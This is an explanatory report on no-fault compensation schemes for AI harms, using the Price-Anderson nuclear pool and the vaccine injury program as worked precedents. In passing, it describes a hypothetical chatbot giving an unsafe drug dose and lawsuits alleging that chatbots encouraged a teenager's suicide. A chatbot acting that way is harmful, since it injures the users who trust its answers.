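# No-fault compensation funds as precedents for compensating victims of AI harms

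## What is a no-fault compensation fund, and why consider one for AI?

A no-fault compensation fund pays people injured by a particular activity without requiring them to prove that anyone was careless or that a product was defective. Congress created the National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program for people hurt by common vaccines, and the September 11th Victim Compensation Fund for people hurt in the 2001 terrorist attacks and the families of those killed. A third American scheme, the Price-Anderson system for nuclear accidents, works mainly through compulsory insurance, but some victims also don't have to prove fault. Scholars of AI liability have begun to ask whether a similar arrangement could pay people harmed by AI systems, who would otherwise usually have to sue.

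### What one injured person would have to prove

Suppose a woman with back pain asks a general-purpose chatbot how much of a common painkiller she can take in a day. The chatbot gives a figure well above the safe limit. She takes that much for a week and ends up in hospital with liver damage. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) uses similar examples, questions about safe doses of medicine, to show how liability rules could shape what chatbots tell people.

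Her claim would fall under tort law, the mostly judge-made law under which injured people sue for money. She could sue the company whose app she used, the frontier developer (a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models) that supplied the model, and perhaps a third firm that adapted it for health questions. She must show that the defendant breached a duty of care or that its product had a defect. She must also prove causation, which in a negligence case means showing both that the developer's carelessness led to the chatbot's answer and that the answer led to the overdose. If she proves that the developer skipped a round of safety tests, she must still show that the tests would have caught this error and changed what the developer released.

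She also needs damages that a court will recognize, such as hospital bills and lost wages. If the chatbot had instead misled her into losing her savings, or caused her severe distress without physical injury, she would often have no negligence claim, because the duty to avoid purely economic or emotional harm is narrow.

Finally, the defendant has to be able to pay. If it cannot pay the full damages it owes, lawyers call it judgment-proof, and the victims bear the rest of the loss. One hospital bill will not bankrupt a large developer, but a harm that reaches many people might. A company can lose no more than everything it owns, so even before anyone is hurt, it has little financial reason to guard against losses beyond that.

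In Ramakrishnan's example, a developer worth $5 billion might cause a catastrophe costing $200 billion. Basic precautions cost $10 million and cut the chance from 2% to 1%, better ones cost $50 million and cut it to 0.5%, and the best cost $200 million and cut it to 0.1%. The best precautions are well worth the price to society, since they cost $190 million more than the basic ones but lower the expected harm from $2 billion to $200 million. If the developer must pay for the harm however careful it was, it can still lose only its $5 billion. Its expected loss is therefore $50 million with the basic precautions, $25 million with the better ones and $5 million with the best. Adding the price of the precautions brings the totals to $60 million, $75 million and $205 million, so a developer that considers only its own money will choose the basic ones. If the catastrophe then happens, the victims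 share at most $5 billion, or 2.5 cents for each dollar they lost.

### Three rules for the same injury

Under negligence, the default rule in American tort law, the woman wins only if the developer failed to take reasonable care. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) explains that courts judge this partly by safety statutes and industry standards, so her lawyers would look for precautions that other developers take and this one did not. When the estate of Adam Raine, a teenager who killed himself, alleged that ChatGPT had encouraged him, OpenAI replied that it had tested the model thoroughly and taken reasonable steps. The developer in the woman's case would probably say the same, and she would get nothing if the jury accepted it.

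Strict liability is a legal duty to pay for harm one causes, even after taking every reasonable care. American courts apply it to a few abnormally dangerous activities, such as storing explosives in populated areas, and in a mixed form to makers of defective products. Under strict liability, the woman no longer has to show that the developer was careless, though in a product case she must show a defect. She also still has to identify the responsible company, prove that its chatbot caused the injury, and collect the money.

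Under no-fault compensation, she would file a claim with a fund. Haykel (2025) writes in *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net*, a report for the policy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, that the fund needs to verify only that harm occurred and that it falls within a covered category. Nobody has to examine how the developer tested its model, and she can be paid even if the developer has gone out of business, provided the fund has money. But somebody still has to determine causation, which means deciding whether her liver was damaged by the chatbot's answer or by something else, such as years of heavy drinking or a misread label.

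The rules would differ further if the chatbot had suggested a sensible diagnosis that happened to be wrong. Negligence law would probably give her nothing, since even a careful developer's model can make that mistake. General strict liability would make the developer pay, and Ramakrishnan objects that developers would then hold back medical tools that help far more people than they hurt. A fund could pay her while spreading the cost across an industry or the public, which weakens that objection. But it would pay her only if its rules covered reasonable mistakes.

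### The six choices behind any scheme

That is one of six choices that define a scheme. Designers must also decide what event triggers payment, which could be a type of accident, a dose of a listed product, or one particular disaster. They decide whether only people with bodily injuries are eligible or owners of damaged property are too. To decide causation, a court can weigh the evidence case by case, or officials can use an injury table, which lists injuries that the law presumes a product caused if they appear within a stated time. Awards can track ordinary court damages or follow a fixed schedule, sometimes with a deduction, called a collateral-source offset, for money the victim receives elsewhere, such as life insurance. The money can come from a surcharge on the product, from insurance premiums or from taxpayers.

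The sixth choice, whether claimants may still sue, causes the most argument. Before Congress created the vaccine program, a National Academies committee compared several options in *Vaccine Injury Compensation and Liability Remedies*. A fund could be an optional alternative to the courts. The threat of lawsuits would still put some pressure on manufacturers to be careful, but this option would do little to reassure those who fear unpredictable verdicts. A fund could instead replace suits against manufacturers, and its administrators could pursue misconduct themselves. The committee expected this to relieve manufacturers at once, but worried that the administrators might not pursue misconduct very hard. Under a third option, a board would review every claim first, and claimants could then take the compensation or go to court.

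The three American schemes settled these questions in quite different ways.

| Choice | Price-Anderson | Vaccine program | September 11th fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triggering event | Nuclear incident at a covered facility | Injury after a covered vaccine | The 2001 attacks and their aftermath |
| Who is eligible | People with injury or property claims | Injured people; families of the dead | Physically injured people; families of the dead |
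| How causation is decided | Proof in court | Injury table, or proof case by case | Fund administrators review each claim |
| How awards are set | Court damages or settlement, under a cap | Categories and limits in the statute | Individual calculation, less offsets |
| Who pays | Operator's insurer, then all reactor operators | Tax on vaccines | Federal government |
| May claimants still sue? | Yes; suing is the normal route | Usually only after going through the program | Claimants give up most suits |

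They are also different kinds of scheme, which matters when people cite them together as precedents. Price-Anderson is compulsory liability insurance backed by an industry pool. Under the U.S. Code's *Indemnification and limitation of liability*, the operator of a large reactor must buy as much private liability cover as it can get on reasonable terms. It must also join a plan under which every operator pays a retrospective premium, but only after one of them causes a loss greater than its own insurance covers.

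Two other features of the nuclear system often come up in debates about AI. One is liability channeling, a rule that directs all claims from an accident to one party instead of suppliers or others. Price-Anderson has much the same effect through "omnibus" cover, which pays on behalf of whoever turns out to be liable. Brown (2021), in a submission to the Department of Energy for a group of nuclear contractors, argues that this makes claims quicker to process and settle. The other feature is a liability cap, a legal maximum on what the responsible parties must pay for one event. The Congressional Research Service (2018) reports that critics regard the cap as an unjustified subsidy to nuclear power, while supporters answer that victims get a more certain source of payment than ordinary lawsuits might provide.

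Price-Anderson comes close to no-fault compensation only in what the regulations call an extraordinary nuclear occurrence. The Code of Federal Regulations then requires the insurance policies and indemnity agreements to waive certain legal defenses. Brown calls the result "a type of 'no-fault' coverage", though victims must still bring liability claims and prove that the accident caused their injuries.

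The vaccine program is a standing no-fault fund, meaning its rules and funding exist before any given patient gets hurt. Congress created the September 11th fund after the attacks, so beforehand its beneficiaries had no promise to rely on and the eventual payer could not collect premiums.

### Why claims over AI are hard to win

Opacity is the difficulty scholars mention most. Tort claims generally depend on whether the defendant could have foreseen this sort of harm, and Lior (2024) points out in *Holding AI Accountable* that AI companies often say they cannot know how an algorithm reached a harmful decision. Ramakrishnan thinks the worry about proving carelessness is overblown. Courts judge negligent drivers and surgeons without understanding the human brain, and they can judge a developer by its policies, its release decisions and its product's accident record. Proving causation is a more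 serious obstacle, but judges often ease that burden for plaintiffs who have strong evidence of carelessness.

The number of firms involved adds to the expense. Developers, deployers and users can each blame the others, and the victim is often one of the users. Haykel shows how much the victim's compensation then depends on where she sues. If a jury found the woman half to blame for trusting a chatbot over the label on the bottle, she would recover nothing in Alabama, Maryland, North Carolina, Virginia or the District of Columbia, where even 1% of the blame bars a claim. Ten other states would also deny her claim if she were exactly half to blame. In 35 more, she could recover half her damages.

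Victims may have no evidence linking their harm to a model. Van der Merwe and colleagues observe that someone whose bank login is stolen with the help of AI may never learn that AI played any part. Even a victim who suspects it may be unable to show which model the thief used. Developers can log what users do with a model they run on their own servers, but usually not with one they publish for anyone to download. Ramakrishnan concludes that publishing a model this way, which is the riskier way to release it, can also leave less proof of causation.

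The law itself is unsettled. American courts have traditionally treated software as a service rather than a product, which keeps it outside strict product liability. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a suit over a chatbot's conversations with a minor, a federal court held that the chatbot was a product for claims about its design, such as its lack of age checks, but dismissed parts of the claim that rested on what the chatbot expressed. The woman's complaint is about a wrong number in an answer, so her claim could be weaker for the same reason. *Garcia* later settled. As of August 2026, suits over health-related AI had generally produced no rulings on the merits, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence in Health* (2026). European law is moving faster. The EU's product liability directive covers software, including AI, and member states have until December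 2026 to write it into national law, according to *AI Product Liability* (2026), a briefing by the law firm K&L Gates.

Some lawsuits could still succeed. Ramakrishnan expects that victims of the most flagrant malfunctions could usually find evidence of negligence if they had enough time and money. But many injured people have little of either, and the cost of searching for that evidence lowers what they can expect from a settlement.

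### What a promise made in advance is worth

Before the injury, the woman is a risk-bearer, meaning a person exposed to a possible harm from an activity, whether or not she chose it or gains from it. Someone who has never used a chatbot is also a risk-bearer if their hospital could lose its computers to an AI-assisted attack. Neither can know which company will cause the harm, whether that company will have been careless, or whether it will have any money left. The value of a right to sue depends on all three, while the value of a promised payment backed by money or compulsory insurance depends on them much less.

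Private insurance may not fill the gap. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission explains that American property and liability policies exclude nuclear accidents because Price-Anderson covers them, so households near a reactor rely on the public scheme. There is also a fairness argument, which the National Academies committee made for vaccines: a society that promotes or requires them for the public good owes something to the few people they injure. This argument applies only partly to AI, because governments do not require anyone to consult a chatbot, though many people bear risks from AI that they never agreed to.

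A fund also has drawbacks. If developers expect a common pool to pay for their mistakes, they may spend less on avoiding them, a problem called moral hazard. Insurance settles who pays, but *Acting with AI* (2026), a proposal for liability rules for AI agents, treats who is responsible, and why, as a separate question the law must still answer. Lawsuits also bring out information. The Raine complaint alleges that OpenAI rushed a model to market over the objections of its own safety staff, and a claims office that never asks about fault has no reason to investigate that allegation.

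These costs have not put most scholars off the basic idea. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) finds substantial academic support for no-fault compensation where AI makes causation hard to prove and spreads responsibility thinly, but much less support for funding it entirely through the state. Ramakrishnan sees a case for a government scheme but asks why it should help only people injured by AI, when someone hurt in another way may need the money just as badly.

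How much a risk-bearer can rely on such a promise depends on its terms. If damages from a nuclear accident exceed the liability cap, the U.S. Code commits Congress to review the accident and take whatever action it decides is necessary to compensate the public, but the Code does not appropriate the money.

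## How does the Price-Anderson nuclear pool pay victims?

In the 1950s Congress wanted private companies to build nuclear power plants, but a serious accident, though it seemed unlikely, could cost far more than insurers would cover. Utilities and their suppliers told Congress they would probably stay out of the business unless the law limited what they could owe. Congress had two aims for the 1957 law, according to *The Price-Anderson Act* (2021), a report by Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors. Congress wanted to make money available to the public after an accident and to remove the threat of enormous claims that kept companies away.

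Under the original Price-Anderson Act, the operator of a large reactor bought $60 million of liability insurance, the most that private insurers would sell. If an accident cost the public more than that, the federal government would pay up to another $500 million. This gave victims a payer that could not go bankrupt, but nobody owed them more than $560 million between them.

### How the industry replaced the government

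In 1965 Congress decided to cut the government's share by a dollar for every extra dollar of insurance that private companies offered. In 1975 it created the industry pool, with retrospective premiums of up to $5 million for each large reactor. By November 1982, when the NRC licensed the 80th large reactor, the pool could raise $400 million and private insurers offered $160 million. The combined $560 million eliminated the government's share.

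Inflation made it easier for the government to withdraw. The cap had stayed at $560 million for 25 years, so by the time the government left, its value in 2019 prices had fallen about 70%, from about $5 billion to $1.48 billion. Congress corrected this in 1988 by raising each reactor's maximum payment from $5 million to $63 million, and the NRC now adjusts that figure for inflation. By 2020 the cap was $13.4 billion, well over twice its original value in real terms.

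### Who pays today

An operator must now carry $500 million of insurance for each plant site, however many reactors it has. The only seller is American Nuclear Insurers, a group of insurance companies that share the risk. A site with one reactor paid an average premium of about $1.1 million in 2025, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. The insurers charge more for bigger reactors and for those near large populations, and they adjust the price for a plant's operating record. They hold about three-quarters of the premiums in reserve for ten years, then refund part of the money, depending on the whole industry's claims. Arceneaux and colleagues report that operators had got back 62% of the reserve premiums they paid from 1957 to 2008.

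If damage to the public exceeds $500 million, every large reactor in the pool owes an equal share of the excess, up to about $158 million. The pool consists of 94 operating reactors and one closed reactor at San Onofre in California. Together, these 95 reactors could owe about $15 billion, and the site's own insurance brings the total to $15.5 billion. If damage exceeds that total, a 5% surcharge raises each reactor's share to $165.9 million and the total to about $16.3 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025).

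The $16.3 billion is also the liability cap. If damages exceed it, victims depend on Congress's unfunded promise to act. Under a procedure set out in 1988 amendments, the NRC would survey the damage, and the president would send Congress an estimate of the losses, a compensation plan and suggestions for funding it. The stated goal is "full and prompt compensation", but Congress would still have to vote for it.

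The dollar figures date from 2025. *Insuring Small Modular Nuclear Reactors*, by the insurance executive Rispoli (2026), described the same two-tier structure in July 2026. That August, the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Energy* (2026) still counted 94 licensed reactors and reported plans to restart three closed ones within four years. Each restarted reactor that joined the pool would raise the cap by up to $165.9 million. The NRC must adjust the premiums for inflation at least every five years and last did so in 2023, so the next increase is due by 2028.

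A version of the 1957 bargain still applies to reactors under 100 megawatts, about a tenth the size of a typical American reactor. These reactors stay out of the industry pool. Under the current formula, a small power reactor needs at most $74 million of insurance, and the government covers the rest up to the old limit of $560 million, which Congress has never adjusted for inflation. Every commercial power reactor now running exceeds 100 megawatts, but some new designs do not, including the 80-megawatt reactor that X-energy plans for a site in Texas. The NRC has been studying whether to require more coverage for such plants.

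The Further Consolidated Appropriations Act, 2024, a general spending law, extended the system's legal authority by forty years, to the end of 2065, although many accounts credit the ADVANCE Act, a nuclear licensing law from the same year. A draft of the report by Arceneaux and colleagues had recommended only ten more years, so that Congress could reconsider the system as small reactors arrived and old ones closed.

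### Two accidents worked through

If an accident did $5 billion of damage to the public, the site's insurers would pay the first $500 million, and the 95 reactors in the pool would split the remaining $4.5 billion, about $47 million each. The law limits each reactor's payment to $24.7 million a year, so the pool would pay about $2.3 billion in the first year and the rest in the second. The operator whose reactor failed would pay the same share per reactor as everyone else. Victims could recover everything they are owed, though some would have to wait.

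If the damage were $100 billion, every reactor would owe the maximum, including the surcharge, and the total would still reach only about $16.3 billion. Victims would get about 16 cents for each dollar they lost unless Congress added more.

| | $5 billion accident | $100 billion accident |
|---|---|---|
| Site's own insurance | $0.5 billion | $0.5 billion |
| Industry pool | $4.5 billion | $15.8 billion |
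| Cost to each reactor | $47 million | $165.9 million |
| Time to collect | 2 years | 7 years |
| Share of losses covered | 100% | 16% |
| Left for Congress to consider | Nothing | $83.7 billion |

The delay would hurt victims more in the larger accident, because the money available in the first year, $500 million from the insurers and $2.3 billion from premiums, would cover less than 3% of the losses. The Congressional Research Service notes that Congress limited yearly premiums to protect reactor owners' finances, and that the limit could slow payments to the public.

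Some operators might also fail to pay. American Nuclear Insurers has agreed to cover up to $30 million of missed premiums after a single accident, slightly more than one reactor owes in a year. If a company with ten reactors defaulted, it would miss $247 million in premiums a year, about eight times that limit.

### What a victim has to prove

Under the omnibus cover, a family that loses its house to radioactive contamination doesn't have to work out whether the operator, the plant's designer or a valve manufacturer was responsible. It could still sue the valve manufacturer, but the operator's insurance would pay. Most nuclear treaties go further and make the operator the only party that victims can sue, whereas Price-Anderson builds on ordinary state tort law, as the Department of Energy's *Price-Anderson Act Report to Congress* (2023) explains.

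Insurers like this arrangement because they can commit only a limited amount of money to nuclear risks. If every supplier bought its own policy, less cover would remain for the operator, and one accident could trigger several policies at once. But *US and Japan clash over meltdown liability in $40bn nuclear power deal* (2026), a Financial Times story reposted by nuclear-news, reports that Japanese lenders have held up a $40 billion plan to build reactors in Tennessee and Alabama because they fear liability for an accident. American officials had told them they would owe nothing, but as of July 2026 nobody had put that in a legal document.

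Whether the family must prove fault can depend on whether the NRC declares an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence." The agency can do so if it finds that a substantial amount of radiation has escaped from the site and has done, or will probably do, substantial damage outside it. The companies and their insurers can then no longer argue that nobody was careless or that the victim was partly to blame, and they cannot claim immunity as a charity or a public body. They also cannot object that a claim is too old if the victim sues within three years of when they learned, or should have learned, of the injury and its cause. The family must still prove its loss and the cause.

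Congress added these rules in 1966, when many states required proof of fault after a nuclear accident. Almost all states have since adopted strict liability, but the declaration still matters. When the NRC has not made one, most federal courts treat the federal limits on radiation doses as the standard of care, so someone whose exposure stayed within those limits will usually lose. The federal appeals court that heard the Three Mile Island cases set this rule.

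Causation is hardest to prove for cancers that appear decades later. A victim usually has to show that the accident more likely than not caused the cancer. If radiation raised the rate of some cancer by a third, one in four of the cases among exposed people would be due to the accident, but no patient could show that theirs was one of them, so all the patients could lose.

A presidential commission looked for a way around this problem in 1990. It rejected small payments to everyone exposed, because people who never fell ill would get a windfall and those who did would get too little. It also rejected paying every exposed person who later developed cancer, because cancer is so common that this would cost too much and make the industry pay for illnesses it had not caused. Yet the commission thought many deserving people would get nothing under existing law. It also examined partial payment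 where the evidence of causation fell short of the usual standard.

The commission also considered replacing the courts with a no-fault agency, which it accepted could be cheaper, quicker and more consistent. But witnesses argued that the public trusted judges to be impartial, that courts could start work at once, and that it made little sense to set up an agency for an accident that might never happen. The commission recommended keeping the courts, with a simpler procedure for large accidents. Congress held hearings on the report but took no further action.

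### One court and a plan for sharing the money

The federal court for the district where the accident happened can hear all the claims. The Three Mile Island accident led to more than 150 separate cases in various courts, and in 1988 Congress gave defendants and the NRC the power to move such cases into one court. The judge still applies the state's law on injuries and damages unless it conflicts with the federal act, so compensation for the same injury can differ from one state to another. Courts have generally refused claims for emotional distress without physical injury.

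A 2015 appeals ruling, *Cook v. Rockwell*, may allow some claims to proceed outside the Price-Anderson system. The court held that property owners who could not prove a "nuclear incident", as the act defines it, could still bring an ordinary nuisance claim under state law. The jury in that case had awarded nearly $1 billion. American Nuclear Insurers fears more such claims, which might fall outside both its policies and the liability cap. Arceneaux and colleagues call the ruling narrow and its effects unknown.

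If the court finds that an accident may exceed the cap, it takes control of the money. Insurers and operators may then pay out no more than 15% of the total, or about $2.4 billion, without its approval. Before allowing more payments, the court must normally approve a plan that decides which claims come first and divides the rest of the money between injuries, property damage and illnesses that have not yet appeared, though it can also allow payments that are unlikely to interfere with a later plan. Without these limits, the people who filed first could take most of the fund and leave nothing for someone who developed cancer twenty years later. The $5 billion accident would not need a plan, because the money would cover every claim. In the $100 billion accident, victims could together receive about 2% of their losses before the court would normally have to approve one.

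### What happened after Three Mile Island

The largest test so far came in March 1979, when a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The governor advised pregnant women and families with young children to leave the area within five miles of the plant. Insurers opened a claims office within 24 hours and advanced money for food, lodging and travel. They asked people to return any unspent money, and families sent back several thousand dollars. The insurers later paid more than 600 individuals and families for lost wages.

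These payments were fast because families had to prove so little. A family had to show that it lived in the area and had left, and nobody had to settle whether the operator had been careless or whether the radiation had hurt anyone. Before 1988, the act did not specify whether it covered evacuations ordered as a precaution, but it now explicitly covers them.

The lawsuits took much longer. The insurers settled a class action over residents' economic losses, but other cases continued, and the last ended in 2003, 24 years after the accident. Insurers paid about $71 million in total, with $42 million going to claimants and $29 million to legal and other expenses. This was about half of the $140 million that private insurers had available at the time.

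Legal costs have taken an even larger share across the whole system. Between 1957 and 2018, American Nuclear Insurers handled claims over 243 alleged incidents, including claims by workers and claims under policies that the act does not require. It spent about $522 million on them, including about $371 million on investigating and defending claims. The insurers say that most of the large class actions had no legal basis and that the courts were right to expose this. Even if so, defense costs ordinarily come out of the same insurance that is supposed to pay victims.

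No American nuclear accident has cost the public more than the site's own insurance could cover, so operators have never had to pay a retrospective premium. Nobody knows how quickly the owners of 95 reactors would produce $15 billion or how a court would divide it. Three Mile Island offers little evidence on either question, because it caused no detectable health effects and its insurers never ran short of money.

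### Why the Supreme Court upheld the cap

Nine months before that accident, the Supreme Court had ruled on whether Congress could limit what victims recover, in *Duke Power Co. v. Carolina Environmental Study Group* (1978). An environmental group, a labor union and people living near two planned plants in the Carolinas argued that the $560 million cap was unconstitutional. They said that if a major accident happened, the cap would deprive them of property without due process and make the plants' neighbors bear the burden of a policy meant to benefit the whole country. A federal trial judge agreed, finding that the cap had no rational connection to the possible losses, encouraged carelessness, and left victims with nothing in return for the rights they gave up.

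The Supreme Court reversed him without dissent. Chief Justice Warren Burger treated the cap as an ordinary economic regulation, which is constitutional unless arbitrary or irrational. Congress wanted private companies to build nuclear plants, and limiting their liability was a rational way to persuade them. Any figure would be somewhat arbitrary, but the Court thought $560 million acceptable because a larger accident seemed very unlikely and Congress had promised to act if one occurred.

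The Court also rejected the argument about carelessness, because the NRC regulated safety and an operator that caused a serious accident could lose its plant and go bankrupt. The Three Mile Island accident gives this reasoning some support, since cleaning up the site cost about $973 million, nearly fourteen times what the insurers spent on the public's claims.

The Court doubted that the Constitution required Congress to give victims anything in return for the cap, but found that the act gave them a fair substitute anyway. Victims would have an assured fund and would not have to prove fault after a major release, whereas a lawsuit against a utility might exhaust the company's money early on. The Court also gave weight to a promise from Congress that victims cannot enforce. Because the Court was deciding only what Congress may do, under a test that is easy to pass, it did not have to decide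 whether the cap was generous enough or whether a different arrangement would treat victims better.

### Is the cap a subsidy?

Critics say Price-Anderson is a subsidy because operators don't have to buy insurance against the worst accidents. The size of the subsidy depends on how likely those accidents are. Arceneaux and colleagues collected estimates for eight reactors from the risk studies that operators submit when they renew their licenses. The most expensive accident in each study would cost between $6 billion and $56.8 billion outside the plant. At four of the eight reactors, it would exceed today's liability cap.

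The highest figure was for Fermi 2, near Detroit. The study put the chance of that accident at 0.00072% a year, or roughly once in 140,000 years. About $40 billion of the cost would be above the cap, so the expected uncovered loss is about $290,000 a year, a quarter of the average premium for a site with one reactor. This is a crude minimum, because it counts only one kind of accident at one plant, and a private insurer would charge much more than the expected loss to keep $40 billion available. The figure also relies on the operator's estimate of the risk. If the accident were a hundred times more likely, the expected loss would be $29 million a year. Critics can point to Fukushima, where damage passed $200 billion, as a reason to distrust reassuring estimates.

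Taxpayers might not provide the subsidy, because they pay for losses above the cap only if Congress votes to spend the money. If it doesn't, the people who lived near the plant bear the cost.

Supporters reply that an unlimited right to sue is worth little against a company that can't pay the damages. Suppose a reactor's owner is worth $5 billion and causes $100 billion of damage. Without Price-Anderson, victims might collect 5 cents on the dollar after years in court. The insurance and the pool would give them 16 cents. The Congressional Research Service reports that supporters also point to the small cost to taxpayers. The American system has more private money behind it than the systems of the next ten countries combined.

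This is a good argument for the pool but a weaker one for the cap. Congress could require every operator to join the pool and still let victims pursue the responsible company for whatever remained unpaid. In the same example, that would raise their share to about 21 cents. The industry answers that companies would not build or supply reactors on those terms, and insurers say the cap is one reason they offer as much cover as they do. Both have an interest in saying so, but the shortage of insurance in 1957 was real, and Congress has kept the cap at every renewal since.

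Congress could also ask operators to pay more. Arceneaux and colleagues examined the finances of a sample of reactor owners and concluded that they could afford between $20 million and $50 million a year for each reactor. The current annual limit of $24.7 million is near the bottom of that range. Above $50 million, smaller companies and those with several reactors might be unable to pay.

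## How does the US vaccine program decide who was injured by a vaccine?

No accident has yet been large enough to draw on the nuclear industry's pool, but the National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program has decided more than 26,000 claims since 1988. Congress created the vaccine program for much the same reason as the pool. Vaccine makers were leaving the market, which they blamed on the threat of lawsuits, and the government wanted them to stay.

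Most of the suits concerned DTP, a combined vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough. Many parents came to fear that it caused brain damage, partly because of sensational television programs, according to *Federal Vaccine Injury Compensation Programs* (2026), a briefing by the health policy research group KFF. The Supreme Court later described the results in *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* (2011). DTP manufacturers faced nine product-liability suits between 1978 and 1981, and more than 200 a year by the mid-1980s. Two of the three American manufacturers quit, and the third, Lederle, estimated that it could owe 200 times its annual sales. When Lederle had production problems in 1984, the country ran short of the vaccine.

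Congress responded with the National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act of 1986, which created a program to compensate injured people and protected manufacturers from most suits. The program covered six vaccines at first and now covers 16, including the seasonal flu vaccine.

### One petition, from filing to payment

Suppose a man develops Guillain-Barré syndrome, in which the immune system attacks the nerves, ten days after a flu shot, and he still has trouble walking a year later. He meets the program's severity rule because the effects have lasted more than six months, and he has three years from his first symptom to file a claim.

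A person claiming a vaccine injury files a petition with the Office of Special Masters, part of the US Court of Federal Claims. The opposing party is the Secretary of Health and Human Services (HHS), so the manufacturer takes no part. Medical reviewers at the Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), the HHS agency that runs the program, study the petitioner's records. Justice Department lawyers then argue the government's side before a special master, a court officer who works much like a judge. The Congressional Research Service's *The Vaccine Injury Compensation Program and the Office of Special Masters* (2026) explains that special masters can hold hearings or decide on the written record alone.

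The man can win in three ways. HHS can concede that he deserves compensation, the special master can rule for him, or the two sides can settle. HRSA's *Data & Statistics* shows that of the 11,050 people who won compensation on petitions filed from 2006 to 2024, 59% settled, 36% received a concession and 5% won a ruling. When HHS settles, it does not accept that the vaccine caused the injury and the court makes no finding, so in most cases where the program pays, nobody officially decides whether a vaccine injured the claimant.

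An award covers medical care, lost earnings, and up to $250,000 for pain and suffering. If the man has $50,000 in medical bills that his insurance did not cover, $80,000 in lost wages, and pain that a jury might value at $600,000, he can receive $380,000. The program never awards punitive damages. If the illness had killed him, his estate would have received a death benefit of $250,000.

Congress has never raised either $250,000 limit. That amount in 1988 had the buying power of more than $600,000 today. But the total award has no cap, so a child who needs decades of nursing care can receive millions.

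The program also pays the claimant's lawyer, who may not charge him anything extra. It usually pays even if the claim fails, provided it was filed in good faith and had a reasonable basis. People with small claims can therefore find a lawyer, which is often difficult in ordinary courts because lawyers there typically take a share of what they win.

If the special master rules against a claimant, the claimant has 30 days to ask a judge of the Court of Federal Claims to review the decision, and can then go to the Federal Circuit, a federal appeals court. The government can appeal too. Both courts decide questions of law afresh but normally accept the special master's findings of fact, so a claimant who loses because the special master believed the government's expert will rarely win on appeal.

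### The same illness on and off the table

The injury table makes the man's case easy to prove. For flu vaccines, it lists Guillain-Barré syndrome that begins between 3 and 42 days after the shot, so he doesn't have to show that the vaccine caused his illness. The government can defeat the claim only by proving that something else probably caused it, such as a stomach infection known to trigger the syndrome.

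Now suppose a woman develops the same illness ten days after a tetanus booster. The table lists several injuries for tetanus vaccines, but not Guillain-Barré syndrome. She can still file a claim, but she will need medical experts to help prove that the vaccine caused her illness. If the evidence is evenly balanced, her claim will fail, even though the man's would succeed.

Because it relies on the table, the program will also pay some people whom the vaccine did not hurt. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) estimates that when flu shots raise the risk of Guillain-Barré syndrome, they cause one or two extra cases per million doses. But roughly 10 to 20 people per million develop the syndrome every year anyway, so one or two of every million people who get a flu shot would fall ill by coincidence during the table's 40-day window. On these figures, roughly half of the people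 who qualify for the presumption would have become ill without the shot, and nobody can identify them.

The presidential commission on nuclear accidents rejected this kind of overpayment for cancer, but Guillain-Barré syndrome is rare enough for the vaccine program to pay everyone who develops it within the time window. The calculation also requires knowing how often the illness occurs without a vaccine. An injury table for AI would need similar figures for each harm it listed.

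### What the Althen test requires

To prove that the vaccine injured her, the woman would have to meet the test that the Federal Circuit set out in *Althen v. Secretary of Health and Human Services* (2005). She would need to provide a medical theory connecting the vaccine to the injury, a logical sequence of cause and effect showing that the vaccine caused her illness, and evidence that the illness began at a time that fits the theory.

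Her expert might say that antibodies the body makes in response to the vaccine can attack nerves by mistake. For the second part, she could use her neurologist's notes, especially if the neurologist had ruled out a recent infection and blamed the shot. For the third, her expert would explain why such an immune reaction takes about ten days to appear.

The decision made such claims easier to win. Margaret Althen had developed inflammation of the optic nerve and brain after vaccines for tetanus and hepatitis A, and a special master had rejected her claim because she had no published research supporting her theory. The appeals court held that the law did not require published research. It said claimants could rely on circumstantial evidence and their doctors' opinions, and special masters should resolve close calls in favor of the injured. If published research were required, people with very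 rare reactions could almost never win, because researchers may not have studied enough cases to publish anything.

But a plausible theory is not enough. In *Boatmon v. Secretary of Health and Human Services* (2019), the parents of a baby who died the day after receiving several vaccines had persuaded a special master that the shots contributed to sudden infant death syndrome. The Federal Circuit upheld a judge's reversal of the award because the special master had accepted a theory that was only plausible, and the law required one that was sound and reliable. The woman must therefore show that the vaccine more likely than not caused her illness, as she would in an ordinary negligence case, but she does not have to prove that anyone was careless.

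### The limited right to sue

Claimants who accept the special master's judgment keep any award but give up the right to sue the manufacturer or whoever gave the shot. Those who reject it lose any award but may sue in an ordinary court. Claimants can also withdraw and sue if the special master has not decided within 240 days. With a few exceptions, such as claims for $1,000 or less, claimants must go through the program before suing.

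*Bruesewitz* greatly weakened the right to sue. Hannah Bruesewitz had a DTP shot at six months old, in 1992, and began having seizures within a day. In March 1995, HHS removed her condition, residual seizure disorder, from the table for that vaccine. Her parents filed a petition the next month. A special master denied the claim, and the family sued the manufacturer for failing to sell a safer design.

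Under the 1986 Act, manufacturers are not liable for "unavoidable" side effects if they made the vaccine properly and gave proper warnings. The family argued that a side effect is avoidable if a better design would have prevented it. The Supreme Court rejected this argument by six votes to two. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote that a different design could always have avoided a side effect, so the family's reading would make the word "unavoidable" meaningless. People can still sue over a contaminated batch or a failure to warn doctors, but not on the grounds that a company could have designed a safer vaccine.

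Justice Sonia Sotomayor objected in dissent that nobody would now make companies keep improving their designs. Regulators decide whether a vaccine is safe enough to sell, but do not generally require manufacturers to adopt the safest design available. Scalia replied that Congress had chosen experts at federal agencies, rather than juries, to judge designs. The Court had similarly relied on regulators when it upheld the nuclear liability cap.

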